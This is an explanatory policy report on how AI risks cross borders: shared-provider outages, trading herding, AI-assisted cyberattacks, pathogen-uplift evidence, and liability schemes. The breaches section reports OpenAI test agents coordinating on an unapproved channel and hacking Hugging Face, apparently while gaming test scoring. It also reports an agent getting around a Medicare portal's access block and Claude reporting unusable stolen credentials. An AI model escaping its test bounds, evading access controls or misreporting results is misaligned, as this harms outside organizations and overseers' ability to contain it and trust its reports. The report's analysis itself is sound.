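Amazon's 15-hour outage began in Virginia, when a blank record kept other software from finding an important database. Amazon fixed this in about three hours, but most of the outage came afterwards. The system that starts new virtual servers also relied on the database and had built up a backlog it couldn't clear, and the problems spread to the software that directs network traffic. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received more than 17 million reports from over 60 countries. One person can report several times, so this isn't a count of people affected.

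AI caused neither these outages nor the CrowdStrike failure. Cloudflare's outage comes closest to an AI failure, because the oversized file contained settings for a machine-learning program that detects bots. But the program's output played no part in the crash. An ordinary database change had doubled the file's size, and the routing software crashed because it had a fixed limit on how large the file could be.

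The outages show how AI services can fail together even when their models are working properly. A company that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have found both websites unavailable on 18 November because both relied on Cloudflare.

### When an AI provider fails

AI providers also have failures. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems managing its servers, and the servers could no longer locate one another. Engineers had trouble removing the software because they needed the overloaded systems to do it. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for other companies were largely unavailable for more than four hours. On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and at the worst point roughly a third of ChatGPT requests failed.

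Users around the world noticed ChatGPT's outages, but there is little evidence of serious harm. The clearest measured effect is in the stock market. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volume fell and other market measures changed during the outages. This suggests that some investors had begun to rely on ChatGPT when trading.

### Herding and the flash crash of 2010

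Financial firms can also harm one another with AI systems that are working as intended. One example is *herding*, in which many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time. If their models learned from similar data, bad news may lead all of them to sell. The price then drops, which can trigger more selling.

A fall in prices grows by the same arithmetic as a cascade. If each 1% fall prompts sales that push the price down by another *g*%, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1/(1 − *g*)%. The total fall is 2% when *g* is 0.5 and 5% when *g* is 0.8. Bargain hunters normally keep *g* low by buying as prices fall, but *g* can rise quickly if they withdraw.

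On 6 May 2010, the day of what became known as the flash crash, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion, according to the American market regulators' report. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

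Other buyers pulled back, and the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9% below the previous day's close. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and recovered most of the loss within the hour.

People still disagree about how much the program was to blame. The exchange argued that the program's orders made up only a small part of the selling. American authorities later prosecuted Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders from his home in London that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash remains uncertain.

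The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules and were not general-purpose AI. Newer systems might make the same trades more often, since different language models often make the same errors. But trading firms have a strong reason to avoid this, because a firm that sells just after everyone else gets a bad price. Firms add private data and their own strategies to the models they buy, and nobody knows how much less similar this makes their systems.

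### What regulators have seen and what they fear

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets, and it found limited use of generative AI in critical functions. Both findings count against the view that AI already threatens the financial system.

They are weaker than they sound because hardly anyone is measuring the problem. The board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organization. Few respondents collected data on market correlations, and the board says direct measures, such as stress tests of interacting models, aren't available yet.

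In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Her warning that agents could react alike and worsen a market fall is about what could happen if firms gave them more to do.

Regulators now worry more about cyberattacks than about herding. In late August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of major economies. According to the board's summary of the letter, he called cyber risk the most immediate concern from frontier AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

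Bailey argues that AI could make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws in software, and that an attack on one technology provider could disrupt many financial firms because they share a small number of providers. The damage could then cross borders. Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, quotes him as saying that differences in how well countries can resist and recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". For example, a bank in a country with excellent defenses can still lose money if it is waiting for a payment from a bank in a country with weaker ones.

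A fault at one shared provider, CrowdStrike, has already disrupted banks and airlines in many countries. A comparable attack using AI is so far only a warning. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that companies such as Microsoft have been issuing more patches, but that attackers had not been seen exploiting the newly disclosed flaws on a wide scale by 1 September. The letter containing the warning followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests.

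Martin also describes a worst case from Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite core data in the financial system. Restoring it could take years. If people stopped trusting their account balances, they might all try to withdraw their money, which could cause even banks that weren't attacked to fail. This is a planning scenario and doesn't mean the government expects it to happen.

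The letter also warns that AI could set off a financial cascade without any malfunction or attack. Investors have bought AI-related shares at high prices, increasingly with borrowed money. If disappointment with AI made those prices fall sharply, lenders could demand repayment and force investors to sell other assets, including foreign ones.

### Feedback between AI agents

Besides trading, AI agents could affect one another through prices, messages or shared records in many other areas. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

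- **A single model:** Many organizations use the same model, and its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- **Several models:** Separate models with similar data or designs fail together, as herding traders might.
- **A model inside a platform:** AI becomes part of a large online service that spreads its output. The researchers' example is Grok on X.
- **A model inside an institution:** AI guides decisions in fields such as policing or finance, and those decisions shape what happens next.

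Predictive policing shows how feedback can arise inside an institution. Police record more crime where they patrol more. A model trained on those records sends more patrols to the same streets, and the new records appear to confirm its prediction. This can go on for years without a visible failure.

Feedback can be much faster with several agents. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine an electricity grid where AI agents trade power. The agents might herd, or learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement.

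Herding could strain a power grid. Suppose 200,000 homes have batteries that can charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts, and an agent in each home buys power when it is cheap. When the price dips, all the batteries start charging and add 1,000 megawatts of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The price then jumps and the agents all switch to selling, a swing of 2,000 megawatts. Each agent is working as designed, so testing one battery alone would not reveal the problem.

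Making each agent wait a random time before acting would help a lot here, and grid operators already have ways to deal with sudden swings. Darius and colleagues used their scenarios to identify possible risks without estimating how likely they were, so their suggestion that a mistake in such a grid could bring society to a halt is speculation.

Agents can also create unplanned dependencies. Reed and colleagues note that an agent may recruit other agents to help with a task. A bank's list of its suppliers could then be out of date within a day. In the cascade model, *m* would change while the system was running.

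Breeden says that the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to test which features of trading agents lead to herding. The simulations could replace some of the guesswork, though agents may behave differently when trading real money.

### Ways to stop a failure from spreading

Redundancy, a backup that can take over, lowers the chance that a dependent fails. In the cascade model with four dependents, cutting this chance, *q*, from 0.24 to 0.12 reduces the expected total number of failures from 25 to about 2.

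The benefit of a backup AI provider depends on whether it fails at the same time as the main one. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. The backup also needs spare capacity. If two equal providers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other would need 140% of its capacity to serve everyone.

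A bank can avoid some shared causes of failure by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers. The Financial Stability Board mentions this option but cautions that too many providers can make a firm's systems hard to manage. Breeden raises the possibility of banks taking over one another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks prepared to do in 2022.

*Circuit breakers* stop activity automatically when something moves too far or too fast. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return. Breeden suggests that markets might need similar limits, or kill switches, for faulty AI models. But a badly designed limit can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7%. Traders rushed to sell before the limit took effect, the markets closed early twice in four days, and the authorities suspended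 the rule.

Manual fallback works only if enough people still know how to do the job. A hospital can return to paper charts for a few hours, but a bank that processes millions of payments a day can't replace its computers with clerks. Breeden also thinks it is unlikely to be realistic for humans to approve every action an AI agent takes. For the worst attacks, she and Bailey emphasize recovery from "bare metal", which means rebuilding a system on empty machines without trusting anything the attackers may have altered.

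AI can also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do. Each flaw still needs a patch, and each organization has to install it quickly, because attackers can study the patch to discover the flaw it repairs and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Breeden cites estimates that open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, which limits how long defenders can expect to have better tools than attackers.

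Installing patches quickly is also dangerous, as CrowdStrike's update showed. A company can release an update in stages, so that a defective file crashes a few thousand computers instead of millions. But if the update repairs a serious flaw, the computers that are updated last remain open to attack for longer.

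## How AI agents and AI-assisted attackers cause harm across borders

Attackers have been able to break into unpatched computers in other countries since the internet began, but they have always been short of skilled people. Someone who can break into a well-run company's network takes years to train and can work on only a few networks at a time. AI agents ease this shortage, because an attacker who can run one agent can pay to run a hundred.

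AI agents can harm people in other countries whether or not anyone intends it. If a spy directs an agent to break into a foreign ministry's computer systems, the company hosting the model can look for suspicious customers. But an agent might also break into those systems while looking up a statistic for a user who wanted nothing more. In that case there is no malicious customer to find, and the company running the agent may not know about the break-in.

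### Many copies, any connected target

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of getting into a network each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success and a hundred give 99.4%.

Copies of one model aren't independent, though, because they have the same blind spots. In the extreme case, a model might always get into 5% of networks and never into the rest. Attacking one network a hundred times would then be no better than attacking it once, but attacking a hundred different networks would still get into about five. An attacker with many copies and no particular victim in mind therefore does best by trying many different targets, and has little reason to stay within one country. A clinic in Peru takes about as much effort to attack as one in Poland, if both have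 systems exposed to the internet.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented early case of intended harm is a spying operation that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected among its customers in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

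People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If people still have to do a fraction *h* of the work, one operator can handle at most 1/*h* times as much as before, so these figures imply a maximum gain of 5 to 10 times. Two examples in the report suggest a larger gain. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore worked about 18 to 30 times as long as the person, but each example covers a single phase of an attack and leaves out the work of setting up the campaign.

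The model was also unreliable. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

Anthropic doesn't name the victims or estimate their losses, and its report omits the technical traces outsiders would need to verify its claims. It can see only how its own models are used, so it can't tell how common such campaigns are. Over ten days, it closed accounts as it found them and warned the victims. Anthropic would have had no accounts to close if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

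### Simulated attacks on company networks

Real attacks are poor evidence of what a model can do, because outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, avoids this problem by building simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*, for models to try to break into.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to finish it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

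AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak path for the model to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs completed |
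|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

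(GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem cut it short.)

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be luck. The Zero Energy results are firmer, though a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of completing all 12 runs.

For someone who wants to run many copies, cost matters as much as the success rate. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the median successful run at $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and at $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. At $168 each, a hundred runs would cost $16,800. That covers only the use of the model, and an attacker would also need equipment, access to each network and someone to set everything up.

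AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of about sixfold a year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold a year. The trend is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models now complete nearly all of those six.

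### How a simulated network differs from a defended one

No one was defending these networks. The first two ranges also had no defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms there. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that it had no security team and no incident response, by people or by AI. The faster model's median run lasted more than 15 hours, so a team that noticed the intruder in the first hour would have had plenty of time to disconnect the affected machines.

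Several other things made the test easier than AISI intended or than an attacker should expect:

- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had planned, although they had no login credentials.
- The network was small, and one of the usual security features was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

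Some conditions made the test harder. The models worked without human help, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that they had no internet access. Real companies also tend to have old machines and forgotten accounts that a purpose-built network lacks. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. That is a reasonable claim about ability, but real attacks could succeed less often than the test attacks did, because a good security team could stop a capable attacker.

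Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) interprets the results similarly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he says they don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

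The safeguards may not help for long, because Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months. Companies in countries with few security specialists would then face the same hacking software as British banks.

### Attacks on governments since October 2026

Attackers are already using AI outside simulations. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and shut down several applications. BNN Bloomberg's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reports that some tools were still offline on 19 November.

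Canada disclosed a similar problem on 30 November. Someone had broken into the system that companies use to apply for export permits. The foreign ministry learned of the breach on 25 November, took the system offline and restored it by 28 November. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also took services offline after an attack that the British prime minister said AI tools had made possible (Khaleej Times, *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack*, 2026).

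The known damage is mainly lost services and the work of restoring them. According to Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*, Canada has not said whether the attackers took any data. It also has not named them or linked its case to the European ones.

The attacks may still have used the same software. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) says that the EU's cybersecurity service reportedly found the Commission's attackers using ARTEX, a free tool that lets a language model run much of an attack on its own. Microsoft has since seen hackers linked to China and to North Korea using it. States no longer have to build this ability themselves, and no company can withdraw the tool from everyone who has a copy.

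AI's contribution is harder to judge. Hackers broke into government systems long before they had language models, and Canadian officials say that many of the methods and flaws involved are well known. They think AI mainly helps attackers find and use those flaws faster. If so, the harm depends largely on how quickly organizations install patches. The NCSC now advises them to do it within hours rather than days, which is demanding even for a rich country's government.

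### Breaches that no user intended

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately inside a closed test environment. Instead, about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a board OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agents got into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

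OpenAI let outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack things inside the test, but nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

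In this case, the agents shared their findings over several days, so hundreds of copies could use what one discovered. A developer's records may also be unreliable after such an incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The investigation examined the agents' behavior and did not estimate Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, so this was not a lasting loss of control.

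Other developers have had breaches too:

- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests that went back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a further incident in September.
- A Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's incidents seem to have begun earlier.

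After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went back through its records of billions of test and training runs. It has since told more than 100 organizations around the world about security incidents involving its agents, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. If there were two billion runs, and 100 of them each affected one organization, the rate would be one in 20 million. A fault that rare is even harder to find in testing than the one-in-a-million chatbot fault.

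The true rate could be higher, since the search was still going on. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to search the data.

### What the border changed in the Medicare case

One of the affected organizations was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. When a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government gave to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

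| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
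| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of some program files and settings, and it left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor".

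The delay would have mattered much more if the portal had held medical records, or if a thief had found the same flaw. For most of the delay, 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had detected the breach, so the border had little to do with that part of it. Services Australia could have caught the breach from its own records, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also look at why its systems did not.

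The border probably mattered more during the next 29 days. By then the evidence was in an American company's files, and Australia couldn't ask for it because it didn't know it existed. OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

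OpenAI eventually wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff took almost 36 hours to find the message. Australia's signals intelligence agency heard about it only on 15 September. Two days later, the agency helped arrange a call for the following week with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, although it had already reached the company's Australian staff. A standing contact between the company and the government would have saved some of this time at almost no cost.

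Any country that relies on a foreign developer to report such incidents has the same problem, and smaller countries may get even less attention. Australia is now considering a requirement to report AI-related security incidents, but whether it could enforce one against a company abroad is a separate legal question.

### Obtaining a pathogen and spreading one

A break-in by an agent usually harms only the organization it enters and the people who depend on it. Some cyberattacks are exceptions, such as NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. Infectious diseases, by contrast, normally spread beyond their first victims.

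An outbreak behaves much like a cascade in a computer network. If *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, stays below 1, the outbreak dies out. If *R* is 2 and nothing slows the spread, the tenth round of infection has about a thousand new cases, the twentieth about a million and the thirtieth about a billion. Real outbreaks slow well before that, as people become immune or avoid one another, but they can spread to many countries before they do.

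AI could affect the chance that somebody obtains a dangerous pathogen. After a release, *R* depends on the pathogen and on how people respond, and the disease can spread without any further use of AI. Evidence that a disease would spread therefore doesn't show whether AI makes a release more likely.

The most direct evidence on access is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

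Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could only have detected a large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favor of the internet-only group to 6 points in favor of the group with language models. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial showing it. The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either.

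The result is still reassuring about the models of that time. Hands-on skill seems to have remained a serious obstacle for beginners, even though the models already did well on written biology tests. Some people had inferred from those test results that the models would turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026.

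Developers decide for themselves when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. That statement fits the trial's result fairly well.

Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document on the models' abilities and risks. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

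This is consistent with the trial, which tested beginners. A well-resourced group already has people who can work in a laboratory but may lack the kind of expert advice that a model can give, and a trial of beginners can't measure how much that advice would help such a group. The developer's judgment is harder for outsiders to check than a trial, because the company designs many of the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether its own product has crossed it.

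## How far one country can contain the risk alone

A country that makes its AI developers take more care pays for the extra safety itself, but much of the benefit goes to people abroad. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the expected worldwide loss by $200 million. A country that bears 20% of the loss gains $40 million, and people abroad gain the other $160 million. The country has no financial reason to require the safeguard, because it would pay more than it gains, even though the world as a whole would be $150 million better off. The loss that people abroad suffer without the safeguard is an externality, because they have no say in the decision.

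A country that bears more than 25% of the loss gains more from the safeguard than the $50 million it costs, so it should pay for it even if it cares only about its own people. Countries that bear a smaller share need another reason, and liability could give them one. If foreign victims could recover their losses in full, whoever had to compensate them would save $200 million by spending $50 million. Five countries that each bear 20% of the loss could also agree to split the cost, and each would then pay $10 million to avoid a $40 million loss.

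Agreements are harder to keep when every country has its own safeguard to pay for. Suppose each of the five has a developer that needs a $50 million safeguard. If all five pay, each spends $50 million and gains 5 × $40 million, or $200 million. But if the others keep paying, a country that drops out saves $50 million and loses only $40 million. The agreement therefore needs a way to check that members pay, and a penalty of more than $10 million for dropping out.

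### When one careless developer is enough

Some risks depend on everyone's combined effort. If nine of ten countries act against AI-written fraud, there will probably be much less of it, even if the tenth does nothing. Other risks depend on whoever takes the least care, just as a dike protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a risk of this kind, because nobody can recall the copies.

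The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of *n* developers releases such a model in a given period, if each has a chance *p* of doing so. With ten developers and an invented chance of 5% each, the result is again about 40%. The calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, but they watch one another and use similar tests. The table shows how much this could change the result.

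| Assumption about the ten developers | Chance of at least one release | Average number of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 40% | 0.5 |
| Independent, but competition raises the chance to 10% each | 65% | 1 |
| Independent, but a shared norm lowers the chance to 1% each | 10% | 0.1 |
| All make the same decision, with a 5% chance of release | 5% | 0.5 |

If all ten rely on the same safety test, they are much less likely to release a dangerous model, but if the test is wrong, all of them will.

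If other developers publish similar models only because one has already done so, the chance of at least one release is still 40%, but the average number of releases goes up. The extra releases may add little harm if the first model is already available to anyone who wants it.

### Competitive pressure and calls to slow down

Competition can raise *p* because careful testing takes time. If one developer spends three months on extra tests and its rival spends none, the rival may win customers who never come back. Both might prefer that everyone ran the tests, but neither wants to be the only one to run them. Governments face a similar problem when they fear losing a military or economic lead.

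A safeguard can increase total harm if enough users move to a less safe service. Suppose a service with 100 million users harms two in a million each week, and a safeguard cuts this to one in a million but makes the product slower. If 40 million people switch to a rival that harms four in a million, the weekly number of cases rises from 200 to 220. The safeguard still reduces the total if fewer than a third of users leave. So competition is a poor reason to reject safeguards that few customers would notice.

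In 2026, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Opinion within Meta may be divided, though. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against handing society over to AI in an essay on 22 November and urged researchers to leave their "default path".

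The two main agreements that developers signed that autumn don't limit how fast they build models. The White House accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six American companies, covers monitoring and audits. In the Paris Declaration of 9 November (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers promise to be able to shut down the models they control, even during training, but the declaration doesn't specify when they should do so.

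US President Donald Trump opposed international limits on AI at the United Nations in September, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control it and promising to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In November he said the technology needed watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump says he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both want regulations. He may have meant national rules, which would fit his UN speech. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

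Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives for companies that already have frontier models (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He wants shared rules and institutions instead.

### When development, use and injury happen in different countries

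At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked whether an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She thinks it should, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. It would be harder for Barbados to collect the money than to decide that the lab owes it.

Suppose the developer is in California, a customer in Singapore gave the agent its task, and the agent ran on servers in Ireland. A court in Barbados would first have to decide whether it could hear the case and which country's law applied. Courts often apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, which might help the bank. The court would then have to decide which company was responsible. If the bank won, it might still need a foreign court to enforce the judgment, because the losing company might own nothing in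 Barbados.

Responsibility is difficult to assign even within one country. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company may not know about a risk in a model it uses: the developer may have kept the risk confidential, the developer may not know about it either, or the risk may appear only when several companies' software works together. They suggest dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could control. That seems fair, but it could leave the bank trying to prove what several foreign companies knew.

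Small claims can raise the same problems as large ones. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He dropped the claim, so it didn't settle which court should hear such a case or which law should apply. In the Paris Declaration, governments recognize that the law should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but they don't propose a rule.

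Tran sorts harms into a grid by how complex they are and how long it takes to respond to them, an approach borrowed from the political scientist Louis Pauly. For each kind of harm, the grid lists an example and the usual way of dealing with it.

| | Quick response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | One person's injury: private insurance | Nuclear accident: private insurance with state backing |
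| **High complexity** | Financial crisis: emergency action by governments | Environmental damage: slow and disputed international cooperation |

A nuclear accident has a known location and an identifiable operator, so it is clear who should face a compensation claim. A slow loss of reliable information has neither. Tran argues that AI doesn't fit into a single category, because the same model might give one patient bad advice, help someone attack a power grid, and slowly spread a bias through a country's schools. One compensation scheme is therefore unlikely to work for all of AI's harms.

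### Compensation models from vaccines, finance and nuclear power

During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programs paid people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove anyone was at fault. The programs also covered people in war zones and in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could help people in the same position, though it might be harder to link an injury to a chatbot than to a vaccine given on a known date.

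Tran's main objection is that governments have a reason to cover the risks of vaccination, because it benefits the public, whereas most AI development is for private profit. A taxpayer-financed fund would also leave the developer's incentives unchanged. In the $50 million example, victims abroad would be compensated, but the developer would still have no financial reason to install the safeguard. Charging developers a fee that rises with the risk of their models would help, if somebody could measure that risk.

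The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, is a better model for emergencies than for compensation, because its members have already agreed on an institution that can move money quickly in a crisis. An equivalent for AI might send experts and spare computers to a country after an attack on its hospitals. Tran doubts that most AI incidents would be urgent enough to justify unconditional public support. Tran is probably right about individual injuries, but not about an attack on a provider that many banks share.

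The nuclear model is the most developed. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee. Two international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, use a similar system of layers. They also share some rules that would be useful for AI:

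- The operator of the plant is liable even if it did nothing wrong.
- Victims claim only from the operator, and don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. Lawyers call this *channeling*.
- Courts in the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims.
- Operators must have insurance or other financial cover.
- Claims have time limits. Under the Paris Convention these are generally ten years for property damage and, since a later revision, thirty for personal injury.

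The Paris system requires at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country where the plant is located and €300 million from the member states together, for a total of €1.5 billion. This is far less than the $5.4 billion that the CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies by one estimate, and a small fraction of the $100 billion that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

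Without enough insurance, strict liability doesn't make a developer careful about the largest losses. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident.

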